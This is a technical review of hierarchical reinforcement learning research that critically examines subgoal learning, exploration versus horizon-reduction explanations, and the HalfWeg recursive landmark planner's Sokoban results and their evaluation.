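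A simpler case from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) helps explain the result. An agent must move right four times along a row of five squares. A flat agent learns the last move first and then works backwards one square per episode, so it needs four episodes. An agent with two levels and two-step subgoals needs only two episodes, because it can learn both halves of the route and how to join them at the same time. In an experiment with nine squares, an agent with three levels succeeded almost every time after 3 episodes, while a flat agent took 8.

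Three-level agents needed subgoal testing. When Levy and colleagues removed it, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and their networks gave these subgoals high values. Penalising every missed subgoal, including those missed because of exploratory noise, also worked much less well than subgoal testing, probably because the upper levels then learned to set very close subgoals, which were easy to reach but left them with long sequences of subgoals to learn.

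These results are good evidence that a third level can help, but they do not show what a fourth would do. The agents also differed in H, which in the control tasks was 10 for three levels and generally between 20 and 30 for two. The agents learned which subgoals to set, but the user sets H and the number of levels before training, and the researchers chose by hand how close to a subgoal counted as reaching it.

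### Later work on unreachable subgoals

Reaching subgoals reliably matters more as a hierarchy gets deeper. If a lower level reaches each subgoal 95% of the time and the agent cannot recover from a failure, it will reach ten in a row about 60% of the time. If a third level needs ten such sequences in a row, the chance of success falls below 1%. In practice, agents can often recover, but not after a mistake like pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

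Hindsight relabelling can make this problem harder to see. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that when an upper level learns from relabelled failures, every failure counts as a success at something else. The upper level then keeps choosing subgoals the lower level cannot reach. Even if the agent eventually reaches the goal, the credit is spread over so many decisions that the early ones receive very little.

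Hwang and colleagues' method, SSE, gives the upper level credit for a subgoal only if the lower level reaches it. A failure counts as the end of the episode, so the upper level also loses any later reward. A graph search supplies waypoints on the way to each subgoal, and SSE gives separate credit for the last waypoint the agent reached before failing. These penalties discourage exploration, so SSE adds a second upper-level policy that visits neglected areas. Hwang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods on a range of long tasks. In simple tasks, the trained upper level often needs only one subgoal to reach a distant goal, but much of the decomposition then comes from the graph search, which the designers built in.

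*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) encourages the upper level to choose subgoals with predictable results. It trains a network to predict the range of states the lower level might end up in, and penalises the upper level when this range is wide. On a task where a robot must push a block into a gap and then walk across it, S3 succeeded 37% of the time, against 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC, the method S3 builds on. In a maze, where a slightly different approach rarely ruins the attempt, S3 and HRAC both succeeded about 83% of the time. On a third task, which required pushing a block out of the way, the differences were too small to mean much with only five runs per method.

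Srivastava and Jerath also varied the number of steps between subgoals. Ten steps worked best in the maze, and learning became unstable at 50 or more. Spacing a two-level agent's subgoals further apart is therefore not always enough to reach a longer horizon.

### Where the benefit comes from

Whether more levels are worth adding depends on why hierarchy helps. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible reasons. A hierarchy might make learning easier, because the upper level makes fewer decisions and its actions, such as "go to this spot", have a clearer connection to the task than joint torques do. Or it might help the agent explore, because a robot that spends ten steps heading for a random spot covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

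The experiments used four tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. Two-level agents did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps. The first experiment varied the interval between subgoals in HIRO, separately for training and for gathering experience. For training, any interval longer than one step worked about equally well. For gathering experience, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks, but not by enough to explain the whole advantage over flat agents.

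In the second experiment, a flat "shadow" agent trained alongside the hierarchical one. It took 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's, so it benefited from the hierarchy's exploration without having a hierarchy. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. A flat agent that used multi-step rewards without the hierarchical agent's experience made almost no progress.

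Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and another that pursued random goals. The other trained five policies on the task and switched between them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, and they fell short on different tasks. Switching every few steps almost always worked better than switching at every step.

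Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. The evidence is strong for these tasks, especially because the shadow agent learned from good experience without a hierarchy. But they tested only two-level agents with fixed intervals, gave them a suitable goal space (the robot's x and y coordinates), and did not test transfer to new tasks. The results also don't explain why a third level helped HAC, since adding a level changes both how an agent explores and how it learns.

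More recent work on NetHack suggests the same. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extended SOL so that the upper level could blend several rewards, such as those for exploring the map, finding food and gaining experience points. After 40 billion steps, the extended agent did better than both SOL and a flat agent. Changing the upper level's discount factor made little difference. With a discount factor near 0.99, the upper level gives almost no weight to a reward 1,000 steps away, yet the agent still outperformed a flat agent with a discount factor of 0.9995, which gives the same reward about 60% of its full weight.

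Matthews and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from exploration rather than long-term reasoning. Their evidence is less direct than that from the shadow agent, because they did not test exploration separately. The lower level also kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so it could have done some of the long-term reasoning itself.

### Shorter horizons without exploration

Hierarchy also helps agents that do not explore, so exploration cannot explain all of its benefits. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested offline methods with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Simulated robots had to move eight cubes, solve two versions of a button puzzle, or walk through a giant maze. None of the four standard flat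 methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues blame the long horizon, partly because of how agents learn values. Many methods train the value estimate for one state on the estimate for the next, so errors spread backwards from the goal and accumulate. They demonstrated this with a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One agent updated its estimates from the next state, and another from the state 64 steps ahead, which cuts the number of updates needed to span the longest chain from 4,096 to 64. The one-step agent's values were much less accurate, and its performance fell faster as the chain got longer.

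A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn. The right first step towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of an entire maze, while the right step towards a nearby subgoal usually depends on much less. To test this, Park and colleagues compared flat and two-level agents that imitated the recorded behaviour without estimating any values. The flat agent never succeeded with the cubes, but the two-level one sometimes did. Neither agent explored, so the improvement must have come from splitting the policy.

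This conflicts with the finding of Nachum and colleagues that upper-level actions did not make learning easier. The results probably differ because the offline tasks were much harder, and choosing the right action for a distant goal was a bigger part of the problem. Multi-step rewards, however, improved flat agents in both sets of experiments. The best offline method, SHARSA, combined a two-level policy with multi-step value estimates and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

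Even SHARSA has only two levels, and Park and colleagues list a simple, scalable way to go beyond two as an open problem. One reason few researchers have tried may be that the second level shortens the sequence of decisions to be learned far more than any later level does. In a task of 10,000 steps, a flat agent has to learn a sequence of 10,000 decisions. With sequences of equal length at each level, two levels reduce this to 100 decisions per level, three to about 22 and four to 10. Each additional level also adds a policy that changes during training and can set impossible subgoals.

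### The cost of commitment

A hierarchy can also perform worse than it needs to because it sticks with a subtask for too long. Dietterich's taxi had this problem when a passenger changed destination. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses. One comes from finishing a subtask after a better one has become available. The other comes from training the upper level on the assumption that it will have to finish each subtask, which can teach it to make overcautious choices. (In a semi-Markov process, a single decision can last for several steps.)

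They calculated both losses for a small grid world in which each step costs 1 point:

| Upper level trained to | Finishes each subtask | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finish each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Reconsider at every step | −14 | −8 |

The ordinary agent takes one fewer step when it is allowed to reconsider, and another three fewer when it is also trained to reconsider. An agent that is trained to reconsider but then not allowed to does worst of all.

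Reconsidering at every step sometimes helped learned hierarchies a lot too. Liu and Jing let trained HAC agents choose a new subgoal at every step. The success rate rose from 49% to 72% on one four-legged walking task, and by 2 to 3 percentage points on three other tasks. They also trained Option-Critic agents to cross four rooms with a slippery floor. When agents with eight options could reconsider at every step, those trained for this reached the goal in 17 steps on average, compared with 23 for those trained in the usual way.

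Agents that reconsidered their subtasks at every step from the start of training learned less well, which fits the finding that hierarchy helps with exploration. Liu and Jing therefore recommend that agents commit to subtasks while gathering experience but reconsider them freely after training.

Their guarantee for this approach is weaker in deeper hierarchies. With two levels, they proved that if the upper level has learned the best policy for finishing its subtasks, letting it choose again at every step cannot reduce its expected return, as long as the lower policies stay the same. With three or more levels, this holds only under an extra condition on which subtasks each level can choose. Otherwise, a middle level may be maximizing a different reward from the level above, and interrupting it can leave the agent worse off.

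## How does a six-level recursive planner learn Sokoban from scratch?

The deepest version of HAC had three levels. Pastukhov, an independent researcher, developed HalfWeg, which has six levels but uses only two small neural networks. HalfWeg, Dutch for "halfway", splits the route between two Sokoban boards into two shorter routes and keeps splitting until every piece is at most four moves long. All the levels above the lowest do the same job over different distances, so they can share one network.

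HalfWeg also learns differently from HAC, which estimates the value of each subgoal. During training, HalfWeg tries many plans in an emulator, an exact copy of the game that the agent can start from any board and run forward. It keeps the best plan for each problem and trains the networks to predict parts of that plan.

### From any board to any other

HalfWeg does not learn to solve Sokoban directly. It learns the more general task of getting from any board to any other, because a landmark could be almost any board and every level has to be able to head for it. Pastukhov writes each planning problem as (u, v, b):

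- u is the board the agent starts from;
- v is the target board, including the position of the player;
- b is a direction flag. If b = 0, the plan should end as close to v as possible. If b = 1, it should end as far from v as possible.

Moving away from a target is no use for solving a level, but it helps the agent explore during training.

To solve a level, the agent needs a target board with every box on a storage square. The target must also include the player's final position, which isn't known in advance. Pastukhov tried placing the player on a random empty square. He also tried making a separate target for every empty square and counting the level as solved if the agent reached any of those targets.

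The start and target boards can come from different levels. If their walls differ, no plan can reach the target v, but some plans still get closer than others.

A plan's score is the distance between v and the board on which the plan ends. This gives the agent feedback for partial progress, which Sokoban's sparse reward does not. However, the paper gives no formula for this distance and no link to code, so nobody could reproduce HalfWeg exactly from the description.

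The distance formula could matter a lot. A simple one counts the squares on which two boards differ. By that measure, a box stuck in a corner next to its storage square is no worse than a box on open floor next to its storage square. Counting the moves needed to get from one board to the other would distinguish the two cases, but the program would have to solve a puzzle to compute each distance.

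### Two networks for six policies

The action network, MA, takes (u, v, b) as input and outputs up to d moves, with d = 4 throughout. For each of the four slots in the output, it assigns a probability to up, right, left, down and stop. HalfWeg ignores anything after a stop, so MA can return fewer than four moves.

The landmark network, MS, takes the same input plus a number r from 1 to 5, and outputs a landmark w. The number r tells MS how far ahead the landmark should be:

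distance to landmark = d × 2ʳ⁻¹ moves

This comes to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 moves. The landmark is halfway along the longest plan the level can produce, which may not be halfway along the route. If v is only 20 moves away, the right landmark at r = 5 is the end of the route.

Both networks receive each board as four grids, which mark the player, the walls, the boxes and the storage squares. MS outputs a landmark as four grids of the same size, which need not represent a legal position. If two equally good plans start with different boxes, training could lead MS to predict an average of the two, with a faint box in several places. The lower levels can still use such a board as their target, but it guides them less precisely.

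Each network starts with a convolutional layer, which computes features of every square from that square and its neighbours. A series of residual blocks follows, each a group of layers that adds its output to its input. The networks are small. For Boxoban, MA had 383,124 parameters and MS had 306,372, for a total of 689,496. Using five separate landmark networks the size of MS would have raised the total to about 1.9 million. On smaller 6x6 levels with three boxes, Pastukhov trained pairs of networks with about 106,000 to 1.4 million parameters per pair.

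### How one call builds a plan

The six policies are PL₀ to PL₅. PL₀ is simply MA. Each higher policy PLᵢ solves a problem (u, v, b) in five steps:

1. MS predicts a landmark, w = MS(u, v, b, i).
2. The policy below, PLᵢ₋₁, plans from u to w and returns the moves a₁. The direction flag here is always 0, because the agent should approach the landmark even if the overall aim is to get away from v.
3. The emulator runs a₁ from u and returns ŵ, the board the agent actually reaches.
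4. PLᵢ₋₁ plans from ŵ to v with the original flag b, and returns the moves a₂.
5. PLᵢ joins a₁ and a₂ and returns the result.

Suppose a box has to move four squares to the right across open floor, but the player is standing immediately to its right and has to walk round to the other side before pushing. PL₁ can solve this if MS predicts a board on which the box has not moved and the player is on its left. PL₀ then returns up, left, left, down. The emulator confirms that these moves put the player on the left of the box, and the second call to PL₀ returns four moves to the right, each pushing the box one square.

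The maximum length of a plan follows from the recursion. PL₀ returns at most d moves. Each higher policy joins two plans from the policy below, so it can return twice as many, and PLᵢ returns at most

2ⁱ × d moves

For PL₅ this is 32 × 4 = 128. A plan can be shorter because any call to MA can output a stop.

Adding a level doubles the number of network calls it takes to build a full plan and squares the number of possible plans. With four possible moves, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ sequences of 64 moves and 10⁷⁷ sequences of 128. Pastukhov considers this growth key to better long-term planning. But a single call to the planner builds only one of those sequences and doesn't compare it with any others.

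### The call tree for PL₅

One call to PL₅ sets off 62 calls to lower policies:

| Policy | Calls | Longest plan from each call | Landmark's distance from the start of that plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PL₅ | 1 | 128 | 64 |
| PL₄ | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| PL₃ | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| PL₂ | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| PL₁ | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| PL₀ | 32 | 4 | none |

Each call to PL₁ or above uses MS once, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 landmark predictions. The 32 calls to PL₀ each use MA once. A full plan of 128 moves therefore takes 63 passes through the networks.

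HalfWeg predicts five landmarks before it chooses any moves. PL₅ predicts a landmark 64 moves ahead and passes it to PL₄ as a target. On the way to that target, PL₄ predicts a landmark 32 moves ahead, PL₃ one 16 moves ahead, PL₂ one 8 moves ahead and PL₁ one 4 moves ahead. MA then outputs the first four moves. After the emulator has run them, MA outputs another four toward the 8-move landmark. These eight moves are the first half of PL₂'s plan, so PL₂ runs them in the emulator and calls PL₁ again from the resulting position.

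MA makes up to four moves per call, and only the last of its 32 calls has the solved board, v, as its target. Each of the other 31 calls has a different landmark as its target. Of these landmarks, 16 are 4-move landmarks, 8 are 8-move, 4 are 16-move, 2 are 32-move and one is the 64-move landmark.

Planning also uses the emulator, which runs 31 times during a call, once after each first half. If it restarts from the beginning of the relevant plan each time, as in the five steps above, it simulates 320 moves to produce a 128-move plan. The agent makes no moves in the real game until it has the whole plan.

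### Replanning from the board the agent reached

Earlier researchers had also split routes recursively. Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Goal Trees*, started from the problem of finding the cheapest route between every pair of points in a network. If Vₖ(s, g) is the cost of the cheapest route from s to g in at most 2ᵏ steps, then

Vₖ(s, g) = min over m of [Vₖ₋₁(s, m) + Vₖ₋₁(m, g)]

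The best route of up to 128 steps therefore consists of two routes of up to 64 steps that meet at the best midpoint m. Seven rounds of this calculation extend routes from one step to up to 128.

Jurgenson and colleagues also showed why splitting can help when the estimates are wrong. If there are N points and each round adds an error of at most ε, a route built from midpoints is worse than the best route by at most 4N log₂(N) × ε. For a route chosen one step at a time from ordinary value estimates, the gap can grow with N². Midpoints divide the route into short segments, so errors have less distance to build up. This guarantee does not apply to HalfWeg, which has no value estimates, but the same reasoning may help explain why landmarks are useful.

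After predicting a midpoint, HalfWeg has to finish the first half before it can plan the second. In Sub-Goal Trees, both halves depend only on the predicted midpoint, so a computer can work on them at the same time and fill in a route of eight steps in three rounds instead of eight. *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (2020) likewise uses learned subgoal proposals to split a task into parts, which it solves independently and recursively.

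The slower approach suits Sokoban because a small error can make the rest of a plan useless. If a landmark shows a box in the fifth column but the first half of the plan leaves it in the fourth, moves that assume the fifth column may push nothing, or push the box the wrong way. HalfWeg avoids this by planning the second half from the box's actual position, but this only helps if the error is reversible. A single call never revises the first half, so if those moves push a box into a corner, the second half starts from a lost position.

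### Finding problems to practise on

Training repeats four stages:

1. The agent explores levels from the training set and stores the boards it sees.
2. HalfWeg samples planning problems from the stored boards.
3. It searches for good plans and keeps the best one for each problem.
4. It updates both networks using those plans.

During exploration, the agent repeatedly takes a few random moves or calls a random policy, with a stored board as the target and a random direction flag b. When b = 0, the agent tends to go back towards familiar boards, because boards it visits often are more likely to be chosen as targets. When b = 1, it tends to move away from them towards less familiar boards.

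The agent needs this stage because it has no good practice problems at the start. It has only the starting positions and the boards a short random walk away from them. Until it solves a level, it never sees a board with every box on a storage square, which is the kind of target it will have to reach in a test. As the policies improve, they take the agent to boards that random moves would rarely produce, and these become new starting points and targets.

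### Searching for better plans

For each practice problem, every policy uses search to propose a plan. PL₀ can search exhaustively because there are only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four moves. The emulator runs them all, and PL₀ proposes the one that ends closest to v (or furthest from it, if b = 1).

The higher policies cannot try every sequence. Eight moves already allow 65,536. They use a two-leg search instead:

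1. PLᵢ draws 100 stored boards as temporary subgoals, each with a random direction flag.
2. PLᵢ₋₁ plans a first leg towards or away from each one, and the emulator finds where each leg ends.
3. PLᵢ₋₁ plans a second leg from each of those boards, using the original v and b, and the emulator finds where these legs end.
4. PLᵢ proposes the pair of legs with the best final board.

At the level doing the search, randomly drawn stored boards replace the landmark that MS would normally predict. Most will be poor choices, but only one has to be good. If 1% of the stored boards would make useful subgoals, the chance of drawing at least one in 100 tries is about 63%. If only 0.1% would, it falls to about 10%. The networks learn from the best attempt, so they can improve even when most attempts go badly.

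Search takes a lot of computation. A two-leg search for PL₅ calls PL₄ 200 times, and a full call to PL₄ takes 31 passes through the networks. Together, the searches for PL₁ to PL₅ take up to about 11,400 passes for a single practice problem, while PL₅ could plan an answer without search in 63 passes.

HalfWeg then compares the proposals from all six policies and keeps only the best. A plan from PL₂ can therefore train MS to predict landmarks for PL₅, and a plan from PL₅ can train MA. The comparison uses only the distance to the target, so it does not favour a short plan over a long one that ends equally close.

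### Turning a plan into training examples

Once HalfWeg has chosen a plan, the rest of the update is supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers. The emulator runs the plan from u, and the boards along the way become the answers for MS. Suppose the best plan for some problem (u, v, b) has 40 moves. It provides these examples:

| Network | Answer to learn |
|---|---|
| MA | Moves 1 to 4 |
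| MS, r = 1 | Board after move 4 |
| MS, r = 2 | Board after move 8 |
| MS, r = 3 | Board after move 16 |
| MS, r = 4 | Board after move 32 |
| MS, r = 5 | Board after move 40 |

The last row would be the board after move 64 if the plan were long enough. MA is trained to give high probability to the correct moves, and MS is trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted grids and the correct ones.

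The temporary subgoals from the search do not appear in the table. In a first leg, the agent may aim for one board and reach another, and MS learns from the boards the agent actually reached. HAC's hindsight action transitions do much the same.

HalfWeg also adds what Pastukhov calls refinement rows, a form of hindsight relabelling. The best plan for a problem may still end well short of v, and the examples in the table then show only how to get closer. But the plan does reach the board after move 40, so a refinement row makes that board the target, sets b to 0, and trains MS to predict the same landmarks as before. For MA, the new target is the board after move 4, which the first four moves certainly reach. Even a plan for getting away from v can therefore be used to train the networks to reach a particular board. In an ablation on the 6x6 levels, training went better with these rows than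 without them.

This approach reduces both main problems that HAC and HIRO had to deal with. Stored experience does not become misleading when a lower policy changes, because it records moves instead of subgoals. In Sokoban the same moves from the same board always lead to the same result, even if a better plan turns up later. The agent reached every landmark that MS learns from, starting from u and within the right number of moves, so the training examples contain no impossible landmarks.

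MS can still predict an impossible landmark on a new level. Replanning from ŵ limits the effect of this error during a call, but MS does not learn directly from the failure. HalfWeg has no equivalent of HAC's subgoal testing.

### How improvements spread between levels

The case where the player stands on the wrong side of the box shows how the levels can help each other. Searching every four-move plan is not enough to discover that the player should walk round the box, because the first push comes on the fifth move. If the distance compares boards square by square, the best four-move plan may be to walk to the square where the player should finish and leave the box where it is.

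But the same search can teach MA the simpler skills of walking round the box when the target shows the player on the left of it, and pushing the box four squares when the player is already on the left. PL₁'s search can then join the two skills if one of its 100 temporary subgoals leads MA to walk round the box. The resulting eight-move plan reaches v exactly, so HalfWeg keeps it.

Training on this plan teaches MS that the landmark for r = 1 is the board with the player on the left. It also teaches MA to start towards v with up, left, left, down, which MA's own four-move search would never have shown. PL₁ can now solve the problem without search, and PL₂ can use the solution as one leg of a 16-move plan. A small improvement at the bottom can thus make longer plans possible at every level above, and those plans improve the choices at the bottom. HalfWeg trains all the levels in each round.

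An earlier algorithm, PROBS, offers some evidence that repeated short searches can teach an agent to look further ahead. In *Playing Board Games with the Predict Results of Beam Search Algorithm*, Pastukhov (2024) trained an agent through games against itself. One network estimated who would win from a given position. A beam search, which follows only the most promising moves, looked a few moves ahead and used these estimates to evaluate the positions where it stopped. A second network learned to predict the search result for each possible move, and the agent used it to play the next round of games. Each round could therefore pass on information from further ahead than the search itself had looked.

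In Connect Four, where games averaged 19 turns, PROBS never searched more than two moves deep but learned to beat an opponent that checked every sequence of three moves. Pastukhov took this as a sign that PROBS had learned to use information from beyond its search limit. The opponent was fairly weak, since it moved at random unless it found a win or a loss within three moves. PROBS also learned from the final results of its games, which gave it some long-range information directly. HalfWeg has no network that estimates who will win or how far a board is from a solution, so it can learn about distant consequences only from plans long enough to include them.

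There is also no proof that each round of HalfWeg's training improves the policies. The 100 temporary subgoals used in a search are random and do not include the landmark that MS would have predicted, so the search can miss a plan that a policy would have found without searching.

PL₅ gets less testing than the policies below it. The search for PL₅'s plans uses PL₄ for both legs, so no search calls PL₅. Its 64-move landmarks can lead the agent to new boards during exploration, but they don't directly help find the plans the networks learn from.

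## What do long action sequences from one top-level call show?

A single call to PL₅ can return up to 128 moves before the agent makes any of them in the real game. Pastukhov takes the long solutions HalfWeg finds this way as evidence of long-term planning and describes its performance as "comparable to state-of-the-art methods". Both claims are based mainly on results from Boxoban levels not used in training.

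### Scores with and without search

In the simplest test, HalfWeg calls a policy once, with one solved board as the target and the player on a random empty square of that board. In an easier version, it makes a separate call for each of 36 possible player squares, and the level counts as solved if any of the plans works.

| Policy | Longest plan | Network passes per call | Solved, 1 target | Mean moves | Solved, 36 targets | Mean moves |
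|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PL₂ | 16 | 7 | 0.4% | 14.5 | 0.6% | 14.2 |
| PL₃ | 32 | 15 | 3.7% | 21.4 | 10.6% | 25.1 |
| PL₄ | 64 | 31 | 8.3% | 37.0 | 31.3% | 50.1 |
| PL₅ | 128 | 63 | 12.9% | 65.6 | 46% | 102.8 |

Only the 12.9% comes from a single call to PL₅. The 46% requires 36 calls and running the plans in the emulator to find one that works.

Still, 12.9% is better than the result of a search with no learned guidance. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) ran such a search on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels. It solved only 88 (8.8%), although it could expand up to 100,000 positions per level. PL₅ does better with 63 passes through its networks, so the networks have clearly learned something useful about Sokoban.

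Search raised the scores much further. For each of the 36 targets, HalfWeg ran a two-leg search like the one it uses in training. It solved 79.4% of the levels with 100 temporary subgoals per target and 90.2% with 1,000. The solutions averaged 189.4 and 214.7 moves, respectively, which is more than one call to PL₅ can return. Each leg was therefore presumably a full call to PL₅, which would allow plans of up to 256 moves, whereas the legs in training are calls to PL₄.

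Pastukhov counts 36,000 policy calls per level for the larger search, one for each combination of target and subgoal. At 63 network evaluations per call, that is about 2.3 million evaluations per level. If every combination needed two new legs, each level would take about 4.5 million.

### Failures that cluster by level

Trying 36 targets helped much less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. If each had a separate 12.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

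1 − (1 − 0.129)³⁶ ≈ 0.99

If attempts on the same level were independent, HalfWeg would have solved about 99% of the levels. It solved 46%, so attempts on the same level must tend to succeed or fail together.

HalfWeg succeeds on 12.9% of all targets, and all of these successes fall in 46% of the levels. On those levels, about 28% of the targets work, or 10 out of 36. The player's final square therefore makes a difference on the levels HalfWeg can solve, but HalfWeg fails on the other 54% wherever the player is supposed to finish.

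One likely reason is that the 36 targets differ only in the player's position, so the networks receive almost the same input each time and may well make the same fatal push. Random subgoals send the first leg to more varied places, which may be why they helped so much more. But search also doubled the number of moves available, and Pastukhov did not test the extra moves without search, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

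The one-target test is also harder than the tests used for other agents. A level is normally solved once every box is in place, wherever the player is standing. HalfWeg has to aim for the player to end on a particular square, which may be awkward or even impossible to reach.

### Long plans built four moves at a time

The emulator returns the true board before the action network chooses each block of up to four moves, so HalfWeg does not have to work out 128 moves in advance.

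Sokoban is deterministic, so the same moves give the same result in an emulator as in the real level. An agent that only ever chooses its next move could therefore produce a long plan by playing the level in the emulator and returning its recorded moves. Orseau and colleagues trained a flat policy that chooses one move at a time. In a single run of up to 200 moves, it solved 66.9% of the test levels, with solutions averaging 41.3 moves. If it had first played in an emulator, its recordings would have looked like long plans.

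Unlike this agent, HalfWeg predicts landmarks up to 64 moves ahead before it chooses a move. If a single call involves long-range planning, it happens during this prediction. The number of moves in the finished plan is poor evidence of whether such planning occurred.

### Plan length and difficulty

Plan length would still be informative if HalfWeg used long plans only for levels that needed them. Pastukhov tested PL₅ on 10x10 levels from a custom generator, which also supplied a solution to each level. HalfWeg made one call for each possible final position of the player and used no search.

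| Boxes | Mean moves, HalfWeg | Mean moves, generator | HalfWeg ÷ generator | Solved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 115.0 | 12.3 | 9.3 | 93.8% |
| 2 | 105.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | 76.8% |
| 3 | 103.3 | 22.7 | 4.6 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 100.0 | 21.9 | 4.6 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 101.0 | 20.4 | 4.9 | 79.5% |
| 6 | 97.2 | 19.1 | 5.1 | 79.1% |
| 7 | 98.2 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 82.1% |
| 8 | 96.4 | 17.7 | 5.4 | 79.8% |
| 9 | 89.4 | 17.2 | 5.2 | 79.4% |

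On levels with one box, HalfWeg's solutions averaged 115.0 moves, close to the maximum of 128 and more than nine times as long as the generator's. These levels had the shortest generator solutions and the highest success rate, but HalfWeg's longest plans. Plan length seems to depend much more on how many moves HalfWeg is allowed than on how many the level requires.

The Boxoban results support the same conclusion. Orseau and colleagues also used their flat policy to guide a search called LevinTS, which solved all 1,000 test levels with solutions that averaged 39.8 moves and took at most 106. With 36 targets, PL₅'s solutions averaged 102.8 moves, even though it solved fewer than half of the levels.

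HalfWeg's training does not reward short plans, which explains some of the extra moves. Others may come from walking the player to the required square once the boxes are in place, but that could hardly account for 100 extra moves on a board with at most 64 open squares.

HalfWeg trained only on levels with four boxes, but in the same test it solved between 73% and 82% of levels at every box count from two to nine. However, levels with more boxes were not necessarily harder, since the generator's solutions became shorter as the number of boxes rose from three to nine. The generated four-box levels were also easier than Boxoban levels, with HalfWeg solving 76.7% of them compared with 46% of Boxoban levels.

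An agent doesn't need a hierarchy to generalise to levels with more boxes. Guez and colleagues trained DRC, a non-hierarchical agent whose network carries information from one move to the next, on levels with four boxes. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% and remained above 90%.

### More levels or more moves?

With 36 targets, PL₄ solved 31.3% of the levels and PL₅ solved 46%. PL₅ can also make twice as many moves, so the improvement may not be due to the extra level of the hierarchy itself. An agent that wastes moves will benefit from a larger budget even if most levels have solutions of around 40 moves.

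Having HalfWeg call PL₄ twice in a row, with the solved board as the target both times, could distinguish these explanations without further training. This would also allow 128 moves and would take 62 network passes instead of PL₅'s 63, but it would lack the 64-move landmark. If PL₅ still solved more levels, that would mean the landmark helps.

The same test works further down the hierarchy. Four calls to PL₃ would also allow 128 moves, with 60 passes. At the bottom, HalfWeg could call the action network 32 times, always with the solved board as its target, making it a flat policy with the same budget. This would be a little unfair to flat policies, because HalfWeg's action network mostly receives nearby landmarks as targets during a call. A better test would also include a flat policy trained from scratch with as much computation. Pastukhov reports neither comparison, but Henaff and colleagues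 compared their hierarchical agent with flat ones on NetHack.

The closest thing to a test of depth is an experiment on 6x6 levels with three boxes, in which Pastukhov trained one version of HalfWeg with six policies and another with five. The version with six did better, "but not drastically so", so Pastukhov did not try seven. Five policies already allow 64 moves, which is probably enough for nearly any level on such a small board, so this experiment could not show much benefit from a sixth. It also changed the move budget along with the depth. Larger networks learned better, and the smallest stopped improving early.

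These comparisons are also hard to judge because Pastukhov does not report repeated training runs. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained each Boxoban agent three times. For the recurrent agents, which carry information between moves as DRC does, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.15 to 3.84 percentage points, depending on the network design. Variation of this size could not explain the gap between PL₄ and PL₅ on Boxoban, especially as both use the same trained networks, but it could easily affect a modest difference between two separately trained versions on the 6x6 levels.

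Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Looped Actor*. Their policy passes its internal representation of the board through the same block of layers up to 16 times before choosing a move. They compared it with a policy that had the same number of parameters but used the block only once, and with a policy that had 16 separate blocks and could do the same amount of computation. They trained each version three times. On Boxoban, the looped policy succeeded about twice as often as the one with 16 blocks, and the one that used its block once learned almost nothing. The benefit therefore came from reusing the block, not simply from more parameters or computation. HalfWeg needs a similar test of its landmarks.

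### What the landmark pictures show

Pastukhov provides pictures of the landmarks for a generated level with eight boxes and for a Boxoban level. The Boxoban pictures show the landmarks from every part of a call to PL₅. Pastukhov describes them as easy to interpret at the two lowest levels of the hierarchy, where they show HalfWeg moving the boxes one by one.

These are the landmarks 4 and 8 moves ahead, which are 24 of the 31 in a call. The other seven are 16, 32 or 64 moves ahead and would be better evidence of long-range planning, but Pastukhov does not describe them as readable. A landmark that shows a faint box in several places could still help the levels below, for instance by indicating which side of the board to work on first, but the pictures alone cannot show whether it does.

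Two examples also give little evidence of how good the landmarks usually are. HalfWeg could measure this easily, because it has both the predicted board and the board the agent reached each time it splits a route. Averaging the difference between the two over the test levels at each distance would show how quickly the predictions get worse. An exact solver could also check how many landmarks were legal positions from which the level was still solvable. Czechowski and colleagues similarly measured how many of kSubS's subgoals brought the board closer to a solution.

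Even accurate landmarks might not influence the moves. The action network receives the current board as well as its target, and the board includes the storage squares, so the network could have learned to push boxes towards those squares regardless of the landmark. This is less likely because many of its practice targets during training have nothing to do with solving the level, but nobody has ruled it out.

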